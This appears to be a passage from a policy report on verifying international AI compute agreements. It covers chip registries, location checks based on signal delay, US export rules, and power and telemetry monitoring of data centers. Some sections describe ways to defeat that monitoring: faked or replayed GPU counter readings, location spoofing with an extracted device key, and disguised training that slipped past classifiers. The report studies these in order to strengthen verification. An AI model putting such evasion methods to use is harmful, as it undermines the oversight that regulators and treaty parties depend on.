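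Studies of gaps in tracking signals miss vessels that never broadcast. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites to find these vessels. The radar works at night and through cloud. The images, taken between 2017 and 2021, covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts. That area contains over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea.

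Software picked out objects that were unusually bright against the water, and a neural network discarded false detections and estimated each vessel's length. Paolo and colleagues then used 53 billion AIS positions to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed, and matched ships to detections of suitable size. A second neural network classified vessels as fishing or non-fishing with about 90% accuracy, based on their length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port.

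Radar detections showed that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. The ranges come from different assumptions about the mix of fishing and other vessels. False detections probably make up no more than about 2% of the data. The radar detected over 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long but missed most of those under 15 metres, which are less likely to carry AIS trackers, so the true share of missing vessels is probably higher.

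The three-quarters figure includes many fishing vessels that had no duty to carry AIS and others that were probably broadcasting where satellites receive signals poorly, so it is not the share that had switched off their devices. Non-broadcasting vessels are less common far from land. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that they accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

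The missing vessels distorted comparisons between countries. AIS data suggested that European countries had more than ten times as many fishing hours in their Mediterranean waters as African countries had in theirs, but radar showed fishing vessels spread fairly evenly between the two sides. A compute inventory that relied on voluntary reports could be distorted in the same way, because the states that reported most fully would appear to own the most compute.

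### False positions and jamming

A crew that wants to hide can also leave AIS on and broadcast a false position. British Marine, a trade body, reported that AIS can be manipulated because the system is open and anyone can buy the equipment. An IMO sub-committee has agreed on draft standards that would make tampering harder.

In December 2025, US forces seized the *Skipper*, a tanker under US sanctions, off Venezuela. In the preceding weeks, its AIS signal had placed it off Guyana, while a satellite image showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal. Looking only for gaps in the signal would not have revealed the false position.

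Jamming can produce false positions without any action by the crew. AIS takes a ship's position from satellite navigation, so interference can corrupt the broadcasts of every ship nearby. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, jamming affected many ships around the Strait of Hormuz, and tracking data briefly placed one tanker, the *Front Eagle*, on land in Iran. It would have been unfair to suspect a crew there because of a false position that would reasonably raise suspicion where there was no jamming.

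A third party could make a ship look guilty by jamming its tracking device, or a data center look guilty by cutting its connection to an inspectorate.

### How much suspicion does a gap justify?

An observer can learn something from a gap in a ship's tracking record only if the ship would normally have reported. Almost no vessels off Bangladesh appear in public tracking, so a particular boat's absence there is uninformative. Where reporting is the norm, how much an observer can infer from a gap depends on how often honest ships also go silent.

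An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Of 1,000 vessels required to report, 50 plan to fish illegally this month, and 40 of those 50 will switch off their devices for at least 12 hours. The other 950 are honest, but 40% of them will also have a 12-hour gap if equipment is poor, compared with only 1% if it is good.

With poor equipment, 380 vessels fishing legally stop transmitting, along with 40 fishing illegally. A vessel that stops transmitting therefore has a 40 in 420 chance of fishing illegally, or about 10%, compared with 5% for a vessel picked at random. With good equipment, only 9 or 10 vessels fishing legally stop transmitting, and the chance rises to 81%.

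A satellite then photographs the area during each gap. The images show 90% of the dishonest silent vessels inside a closed fishing zone. They also show 2% of the honest ones there, either because those vessels were passing through or because the analyst misidentified them.

| Chance that a vessel is fishing illegally | Honest gaps common (40%) | Honest gaps rare (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any gap | 5% | 5% |
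| After a gap | 10% | 81% |
| After a gap, if the image shows it in the closed zone | 83% | 99.5% |
| After a gap, if the image does not show it there | 1% | 30% |

Imagery is most useful where ships' tracking signals often drop out for innocent reasons. A gap there is only weak evidence of wrongdoing, and an image either turns it into a strong case or largely clears the ship. Where such dropouts are rare, a gap alone justifies an inspection.

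The same arithmetic applies to the rule that Welch and colleagues used. Its scores imply that about a third of the gaps in their test were deliberate. If only a tenth had been, the same rule would have been right for a little under 60% of the gaps it flagged as deliberate, instead of 86%.

Dishonest crews can also adapt. If regulators investigate every gap, switching off becomes a poor way to hide, and crews may send false positions instead. Suppose 45 of the 50 illegal vessels in the example do this and only 5 go silent. Even with good equipment, a vessel with a gap then has a 34% chance of fishing illegally. Most of the offenders have no gaps in their records, so inspectors would have to check some vessels without gaps as well.

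Satellites seldom pass over a ship while its tracking device is off. The two Sentinel-1 satellites that Paolo and colleagues used covered coastal waters about once every six days, so the chance of an image during a 12-hour gap was roughly one in twelve. By the next pass, the ship could be hundreds of miles away.

### What a silent data center would resemble

A declared data center that stopped reporting would resemble a fishing vessel with VMS more than a ship with AIS, because the inspectorate would know which sites had to report and how often, and could contact the operator as soon as a report failed to arrive. It could make genuine outages rare by requiring a second connection and a backup instrument, with manual reports while either was under repair, but some would still occur. If an agreement covered 200 sites, and each had a genuine outage on one day in a hundred, two sites would stop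 reporting on an average day, and somebody would have to call them.

Some of the lawful motives would also apply to compute reporting. An operator might want to hide a commercially sensitive expansion, as trawlers hide their fishing grounds. A government at war might stop the feed for fear that an enemy would use it to choose targets, as tuna boats stop transmitting near pirates. Negotiators could allow for this with documented exemptions, like the American one for VMS, so that an unexplained silence would stand out.

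Unlike a ship, a building stays in a known place, so a satellite that missed the first day of an outage could photograph it a week later. Analysts could compare the new image with older ones and look for construction, new cooling equipment or unusual numbers of trucks. An inspector could also visit, which is rarely possible with a vessel in mid-ocean.

Radar can show that a ship was in a closed zone, and that alone may establish an offence. An image of a known data center shows only its exterior, not whether operators replaced old accelerators with new ones or what the chips were running. A recount after the outage could settle whether chips went missing. But it would not reveal a prohibited training run that finished before inspectors arrived, because all the chips could still be there.

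An undeclared data center would have no feed to interrupt, so only a search could reveal it, as with the fishing vessels that radar detected and AIS did not. Data centers are easier to search for than ships because they take months to build and stay in place for years, but Epoch AI's survey still covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

The fisheries system depends on an authority above whoever switched off the device. A flag state can order a master to have the equipment checked and can withdraw a fishing licence. An international compute inspectorate would have no such power over a government that had ordered the shutdown, as Iran did when it interrupted nuclear monitoring. The parties would have to agree in advance how long a data feed could be down before the host had to admit inspectors, and what would follow if it refused.

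## Which records of AI chips and data centers already exist?

An inspectorate can notice that a data center has stopped reporting only if it already knows that the site exists and roughly what it holds. Most of that information exists, since chipmakers number their products and data center operators keep lists of their machines. But companies hold most of these records, nobody seems to have combined them into one register, and governments mainly see those that concern exports. During 2026 the United States began to demand more of these records, mainly to keep American chips out of China.

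### From the factory to the second owner

Records of AI chips begin at the factory. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make advanced AI chips, and the makers already mark their chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The foundry that makes the silicon and the firm that packages it also know who designed the chip, and American rules give them a reason to keep that information. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that when a designer is not on an approved or authorised list, the rules presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless the foundry or packaging firm overcomes that presumption.

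Newer chips also carry a device key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. A signature made with this key is harder to fake than a serial number printed on the casing, because a forger would have to extract the key from the chip.

After that the record passes from one company to the next. The table follows an accelerator that an American company designs and exports.

| Stage | What somebody records | Who holds the record | What a government normally sees |
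|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Chip type, quantity, designer | Foundry and packaging firm | Evidence that a chip is exempt from controls, if the firm claims it is |
| Numbering | Serial number, and a device key on newer chips | Chipmaker | Little |
| Sale | Buyer, quantity, delivery address | Seller | Little, unless the chips cross a border |
| Export | End user, destination, license conditions | Exporter and licensing agency | The license file |
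| Installation | Site, condition, configuration | Data center operator, and sometimes the chipmaker | Whatever national law requires |
| Rental or resale | Customer or new owner | The two parties | Usually nothing, unless the deal needs a new license |

The record is weakest in the last row of the table. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). An exporter's file would still list those GPUs as being in Malaysia.

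### Proposals for a registry

Researchers have proposed several ways to join these records, which differ mainly in what would cause an entry to change.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, suggested that chips occasionally store a snapshot of their work. A regulator could compare the snapshots with the training runs a developer had reported. This fails if the developer owns chips the regulator doesn't know about, so the scheme needs a directory of chips and their owners, which would have to change with every sale.

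In a study published the same year on lessons from nuclear arms control for AI treaties, Mauricio Baker described how inspectors might use similar methods to check a state's chip accounts. An account would balance in the same way as a single data center's chip count, but it would cover a whole country and include domestic production and scrapping. The state would update it at the end of each period, and inspectors could compare its recorded imports with other states' recorded exports, although such figures often disagree for chemicals.

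Another proposal would have an international non-profit organisation run the register and update it after each event. The manufacturer would enter each new chip through a software connection. When a chip was sold, the buyer would have to confirm the transfer, so that the seller could not claim to have passed on chips it still had. Both parties would report within about seven days. Cloud companies would report rentals on the same schedule, and owners would report lost or destroyed chips. Small purchases by low-risk buyers would be removed from the register, but their order numbers would be kept in case somebody needed to trace the chips. If everyone complied, the register would be only about a week out of date.

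To encourage compliance, the proposal adds a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, repaid in five yearly instalments to whoever owns the chip. For a $40,000 accelerator, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would be a sign of a problem with the registry entry. But the deposit looks small compared with the profit from smuggling, and a dealer who had secretly sold a chip could keep claiming the instalments unless the registry required proof of possession.

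*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses more on how another country could check a list of chips than on who keeps it. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under its approach, countries would first locate the chips at one moment, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation. Inspectors could count the chips in person and install cameras to make sure that none left the building. Countries could begin these inspections almost immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could report their location to remote servers, which would avoid those visits and might reveal only the general area.

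MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the work recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. The longer work adds that improvements in distributed training will let many separate sites act as one, so a list of large data centers would miss some of the relevant capacity.

### How a signal delay gives a location

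A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its device key and returns. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

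An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Radio links can be up to 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use a radius of 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. Indirect routes and queues also slow real connections, and every extra millisecond adds at least 100 km to the radius. Using servers in several cities narrows the area, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

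Location verification gives only a rough position for a chip. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who expected the method to identify the country. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a news report, cites an Nvidia official who said the company's version was about as precise as other internet-based location services. That could show that a chip licensed for Malaysia was not in China, but it could not reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, or one data center from another in the same city. A compute inventory that lists chips by site would need another source for that information.

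The bigger weakness is the key, which MIRI warns a well-resourced attacker could extract from current chips despite their security. The attacker could then move the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer on time while the accelerator worked somewhere else. This may be an acceptable risk against a smuggler, but a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have far more money and skill, and unlimited time alone with the chips.

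### What American law asks for

The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on exported accelerators. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the House version on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package. The package still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

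The Chip Security Act would require less than the term "chip tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would require every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so the law could produce a location signal from each chip or only occasional visits. Rehman objects that periodic audits give owners time to move things before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspections should be random or at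 very short notice. The short-notice visits at the Rokkasho plutonium plant support that view.

Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). This reporting is event-driven and depends on someone becoming suspicious. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, which implies that companies would do most of the work.

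In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking is feasible. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's announcement at the end of November largely settled whether the checks are possible, but not whether they would withstand tampering.

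Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to certain data centers. It applies when the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or 21 other countries, or in Macau. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

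The rule creates records of chip shipments and of data centers' customer checks. Advanced chips now need a license to enter Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports on the shipments, Morrison Foerster explains. Exporters must also find out who uses the data center. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including whether Chinese owners are behind a customer. If the data center won't supply the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

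A change of use can require a new license even if the chips stay where they are. A Malaysian data center that bought accelerators for local customers, and later rented them to a Chinese company above the limit, would need permission from BIS. An inventory based only on sales and shipments would not show that change. BIS depends on the operator to report it, or on an exporter or investigator to find it.

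Some individual export approvals come with additional reporting requirements. When the United States cleared Nvidia chips for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both companies had to meet such requirements, which BIS monitors, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Chips*. This vendor's account does not give a reporting schedule.

The Chip Security Act and the new rule would not give a compute treaty a complete inventory. They cover chips in foreign countries, so neither would count the accelerators inside the United States, where American companies keep much of the world's computing power. They also give the information to one government for use against a rival. China, which objects to tracking functions in imported chips, would not accept the resulting list as neutral evidence.

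### Nvidia's own list

The closest thing to a working registry is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs. When Nvidia described the service in December 2025, the company stressed that installation would be optional and that Nvidia GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. Nvidia released the service to all its data center customers in May 2026.

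Nvidia has a cloud service where an operator can see its whole stock of GPUs by location. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to read data from the GPUs and send it to the service. On newer chips, the agent also collects measurements of the GPU's software and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand. Unlike a list of serial numbers, they can show that a genuine chip is present and that nobody has altered its software.

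The identity checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, can send data but can't prove their identity this way. According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the service displays only the servers an operator has enrolled.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, young companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Even if each of those GPUs matched three H100s, they would make up only about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity.

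Nvidia's location check uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers could use the results to show BIS auditors where their machines are, so the US government would see the data during audits rather than through a feed. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would check locations in an audit. The company also has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

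### What data centers report

Malaysia is preparing a law that would create something close to a national compute declaration for its own use. Johari said on 12 November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. At that point, 55 of the country's 117 approved data center projects were operating. The declaration would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), and the government expected to present the bill in 2027. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. Without these, the government could not convert the count into computing power or match it to an exporter's list.

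The ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines and may not know who uses them. Tan recommended making a secure and confidential reporting system the immediate priority.

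The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database once a year. They give figures such as energy and water consumption, floor area and reused heat, but the public sees only totals. Operators do not have to state the number or type of accelerators. The Directive also exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, which are among the sites a rival state would most want to know about.

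American energy statistics are even less useful for an inventory. The Energy Information Administration's main survey of commercial buildings samples them every several years and publishes estimates. The estimates can help show how much electricity a type of building uses, but a sample cannot show that a company has left a data hall out of its declaration.

### The entries a registry could not fill

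Software could keep much of a compute inventory current without anyone compiling a report. Manufacturers could register new chips as they left the factory, buyers and sellers could confirm each change of ownership online, and daily checks could confirm that chips with device keys were still running and roughly where they were. Such a registry would rarely be more than a few days out of date. Chips that were never registered, or whose entries had become false, would cause larger errors than these delays.

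Older chips are the easiest of these problems. Many have no usable device key, so somebody would have to scan their serial numbers on site. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up at most 16% of it after two years. They would still amount to more than 15 million H100 equivalents if their owners kept them running, so a state could not simply leave them out.

A registry also needs every chipmaker to cooperate. Nvidia's service does not cover Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar method to track where its own chips are, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, but that record is private and serves to prevent theft. The problem is more serious where a state has its own chip industry, because the government that signed the declaration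 could also control the factory records an inspectorate would use to check it.

Unreported resale is harder to notice because the old entry still looks correct. If a dealer in Malaysia sells 1,000 accelerators to a buyer in another country without reporting it, the registry continues to list them in Malaysia. Chips that report their location would either report a new one or stop reporting. Chips without that function would give no sign of the move, and the dealer could keep filing normal returns. A random check of serial numbers could expose the fraud, but inspectors would still have to find the buyer.

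## What can power meters and chip telemetry show about a data center?

An unreported resale leaves a chip registry unchanged, but the building that lost the chips will use less electricity. Physical readings can therefore test whether the records are accurate. Readings taken close to the chip contain the most detail, but they require either trust in the operator's software or access to thousands of machines. Readings taken farther away are easier to obtain but harder to interpret.

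### From the chip outward

Every recent Nvidia GPU keeps counters on its own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, which cover how busy the processor and its memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing to and from the rest of the server. Software can read these counters once a second without slowing the GPU, while more detailed profiling tools can make the same work take 13 to 54 times as long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible governance mechanisms, reports that the H100 also counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on the links between GPUs.

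The operator controls the software that reads these counters, so it could invent readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a probe, which an inspectorate could own, around a GPU's power cables. A hall of 57,000 accelerators would need 57,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site.

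A meter on a rack or on the building's incoming cable covers many chips at once. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect such meters to take about ten readings a second and suggest that inspectors could clamp them onto cables in existing buildings.

| Source of the reading | What it measures | How often | Who controls it | What it takes to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
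| Counters on the accelerator | Utilisation, memory, power, temperature, link traffic | About once a second | The operator's software | Nothing on recent Nvidia GPUs |
| Probe on a GPU's power cable | Current drawn by one GPU | Up to millions of times a second | The inspectorate, if it can guard the probe | A probe for every GPU, with physical access |
| Server or rack meter | Power of a group of chips and their servers | About ten times a second | Whoever installs it | A meter for every server or rack |
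| Meter on the building's supply | Power of the whole site, including cooling | About ten times a second | Whoever installs it | A few meters for each site |
| Utility's meter | Electricity sold to the site | Usually every 15 minutes to an hour | The utility | The utility's cooperation |
| Heat seen from outside | Cooling equipment and warm surfaces | When a satellite or aircraft passes | The observer | Images, but no consent for satellites |

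The utility's records may show a data center as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same profile. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities up to 500 MW. A data center with its own gas turbines may also take little power from the grid.

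Computers turn electricity into heat, which the building has to remove, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) explains. Infrared images can show that heat, and ordinary images can show the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 equivalents draw about 10 MW. The machines would fit into about 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. A site with a tenth of that capacity can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with a hundredth of it fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

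They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. An operator who deliberately hides a site could also defeat the method above 10 MW.

### From megawatts to accelerators

To estimate the number of accelerators from a power reading, an analyst first removes the electricity that never reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. The minimum is 1, and the excess goes mostly to cooling and electrical losses. The analyst then divides by the power of each installed accelerator, including its share of the server's other processors, the network switches and the storage:

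accelerators = metered power ÷ PUE ÷ power per installed accelerator

A data center that draws 100 MW at the meter and has a PUE of 1.25 delivers 80 MW to its equipment, enough for about 57,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each or 40,000 newer ones at 2 kW each.

The 1.4 kW figure fits the H100, which is rated at 700 watts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies chip ratings by 2.03 to account for the rest of the server and the network, which gives 1.42 kW. The 2 kW figure is a rough estimate for recent hardware. Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs draw roughly 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per GPU, and later chips tend to draw more.

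The 40,000 newer chips may also do far more work. If performance per chip keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, a chip two years newer will do about 2.6 times as much, so 40,000 new chips would equal about 102,000 old ones. The same meter reading would then fit two inventories whose computing capacity differed by a factor of 1.8.

The estimate also depends on the assumed overheads. In the table below, one assumption changes at a time and the reading stays at 100 MW. The PUE values are the 2023 averages in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for specialised AI facilities and for all American data centers. The lowest wattage comes from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which assumes that a server draws at most 8.5 kW. With eight accelerators in each server, that is 1.06 kW per accelerator.

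| PUE | Power per installed accelerator | Estimated accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.4 kW | 57,000 |
| 1.14 | 1.4 kW | 63,000 |
| 1.43 | 1.4 kW | 50,000 |
| 1.25 | 1.06 kW | 75,000 |
| 1.25 | 2 kW | 40,000 |

An inspectorate could narrow this range by taking the chip type from the declaration and metering the supply to the computing equipment, which removes PUE from the calculation. It should also use measured power rather than the capacity in the utility contract. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, operators typically contract for the highest demand the site could theoretically reach, so the contracted capacity overstates the actual load.

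Even a perfect meter leaves three sources of error. The first is idle chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle Nvidia A100, an older GPU rated at 400 watts, drawing 63 to 96 watts. If a third of the 57,000 accelerators are idle and each draws 0.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, the equipment uses about 59 MW and the formula gives 42,000 accelerators, which is 15,000 too few. Chips in storage draw no power, so no meter can count them.

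Efficiency gains are harder to account for in power readings. If an operator replaces 57,000 old accelerators with 40,000 new ones, the reading can stay at 100 MW while the site's computing capacity rises by 80%. An inspectorate that relied only on the meter would have no reason to visit.

The calculation works better as a check on a declaration than as a count. Suppose a state lists 30,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each in a building that draws 100 MW. With a PUE of 1.25, those chips can account for at most about 53 MW, so the operator has to explain the other 47 MW. If the building draws only 40 MW, the declaration could be true, with some chips idle, or it could be too high because the operator has sold some. Meter readings can therefore reveal unlisted chips running at a declared site, but they cannot confirm that the listed chips are there.

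The inspectorate can also learn from changes over time, because a constant error in the assumed wattage affects every month alike. A rise of 20 MW within a week, with no notice of new equipment, would justify a question. The inspectorate would have to allow for the seasons, since cooling takes more electricity in hot weather. If the PUE of the example site ranged from 1.15 in winter to 1.30 in summer, the reading at the building's supply would rise from 92 to 104 MW with no new chips.

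Power readings are an even weaker guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy needed for one arithmetic operation varies widely, so a chip can do very different amounts of work on the same electricity. They calculated the most hidden computation that could be consistent with a power record, as a percentage of the chip's maximum output in the number format of its declared work. On an A100 the worst case was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. The figure fell to about 6% under the most favourable conditions, which included the inspectorate being able to rerun and measure the declared work.

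### Recognising training from a single GPU

Verifying an agreement that limited training would require knowing what the accelerators were doing as well as how many there were. Training adjusts a model's internal values, or weights, while inference runs a finished model. The two use a chip differently, and researchers have tried to tell them apart without looking at the software or data. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 study in which Arefin and Serwadda inferred a GPU's activity from power measured at a computer's USB and HDMI ports.

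Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees, used the counter readings to distinguish training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often misclassified more than half of the data center readings, so inspectors would need examples from varied hardware.

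Disguising training reduced the classifier's accuracy. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and then improved the classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it had not been trained on, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings. The worst result was 43%. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that type every time. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or better even for methods not in the classifier's training data. However, the largest machine had eight GPUs, and frontier training uses many thousands.

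The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the readings from other work. At that rate, one round of readings from a hall of 57,000 accelerators doing no training would produce about 1,700 false alarms. An inspectorate could probably ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips flagged together, as they would be in a real training run. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this at the scale of a hall.

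Gargiulo and Kulp tested the external probe on one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by a distinct dip in the current when the GPU updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so cheaper equipment might suffice.

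They also recorded 680 examples of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise, and tested a classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule to catch that disguise, so this result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

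### Checking declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns what declared work looks like and flags everything else, rather than learning to recognize prohibited training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and fitted the program only to inference and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. Over a full day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

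The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. Only about half an hour was inference, which is too little to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a single model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial one, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector.

The method depends on trustworthy reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the program raised an alarm almost the entire time the GPU was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the recordings included training, the program could miss hidden training. He therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run known training on the GPU to check that the alarm still works. This resembles the daily calibration of smokestack monitors, but the alarm may catch obvious training in a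 test and still miss training that is better hidden.

A reference made from a single inference run is not enough either, since it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An operator that serves many models to changing numbers of customers would have to record far more than Kimpson did, and he did not test how the effort grows. An alarm also means only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake.

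Kimpson also ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings, which came from the same type of GPU, hosted by the same company. The classifier that had learned from examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which he had hidden training alongside inference. But it also labelled as training every recording of a model reading a user's prompt, which is a permitted stage of inference. The other classifier made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. The two projects used different recording settings, which may explain some of the failure. Even so, the 97% accuracy on unseen models did not carry over to a new set of recordings, so an inspectorate would have to test any classifier at each kind of site before relying on it.

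### Training seen from the building's supply

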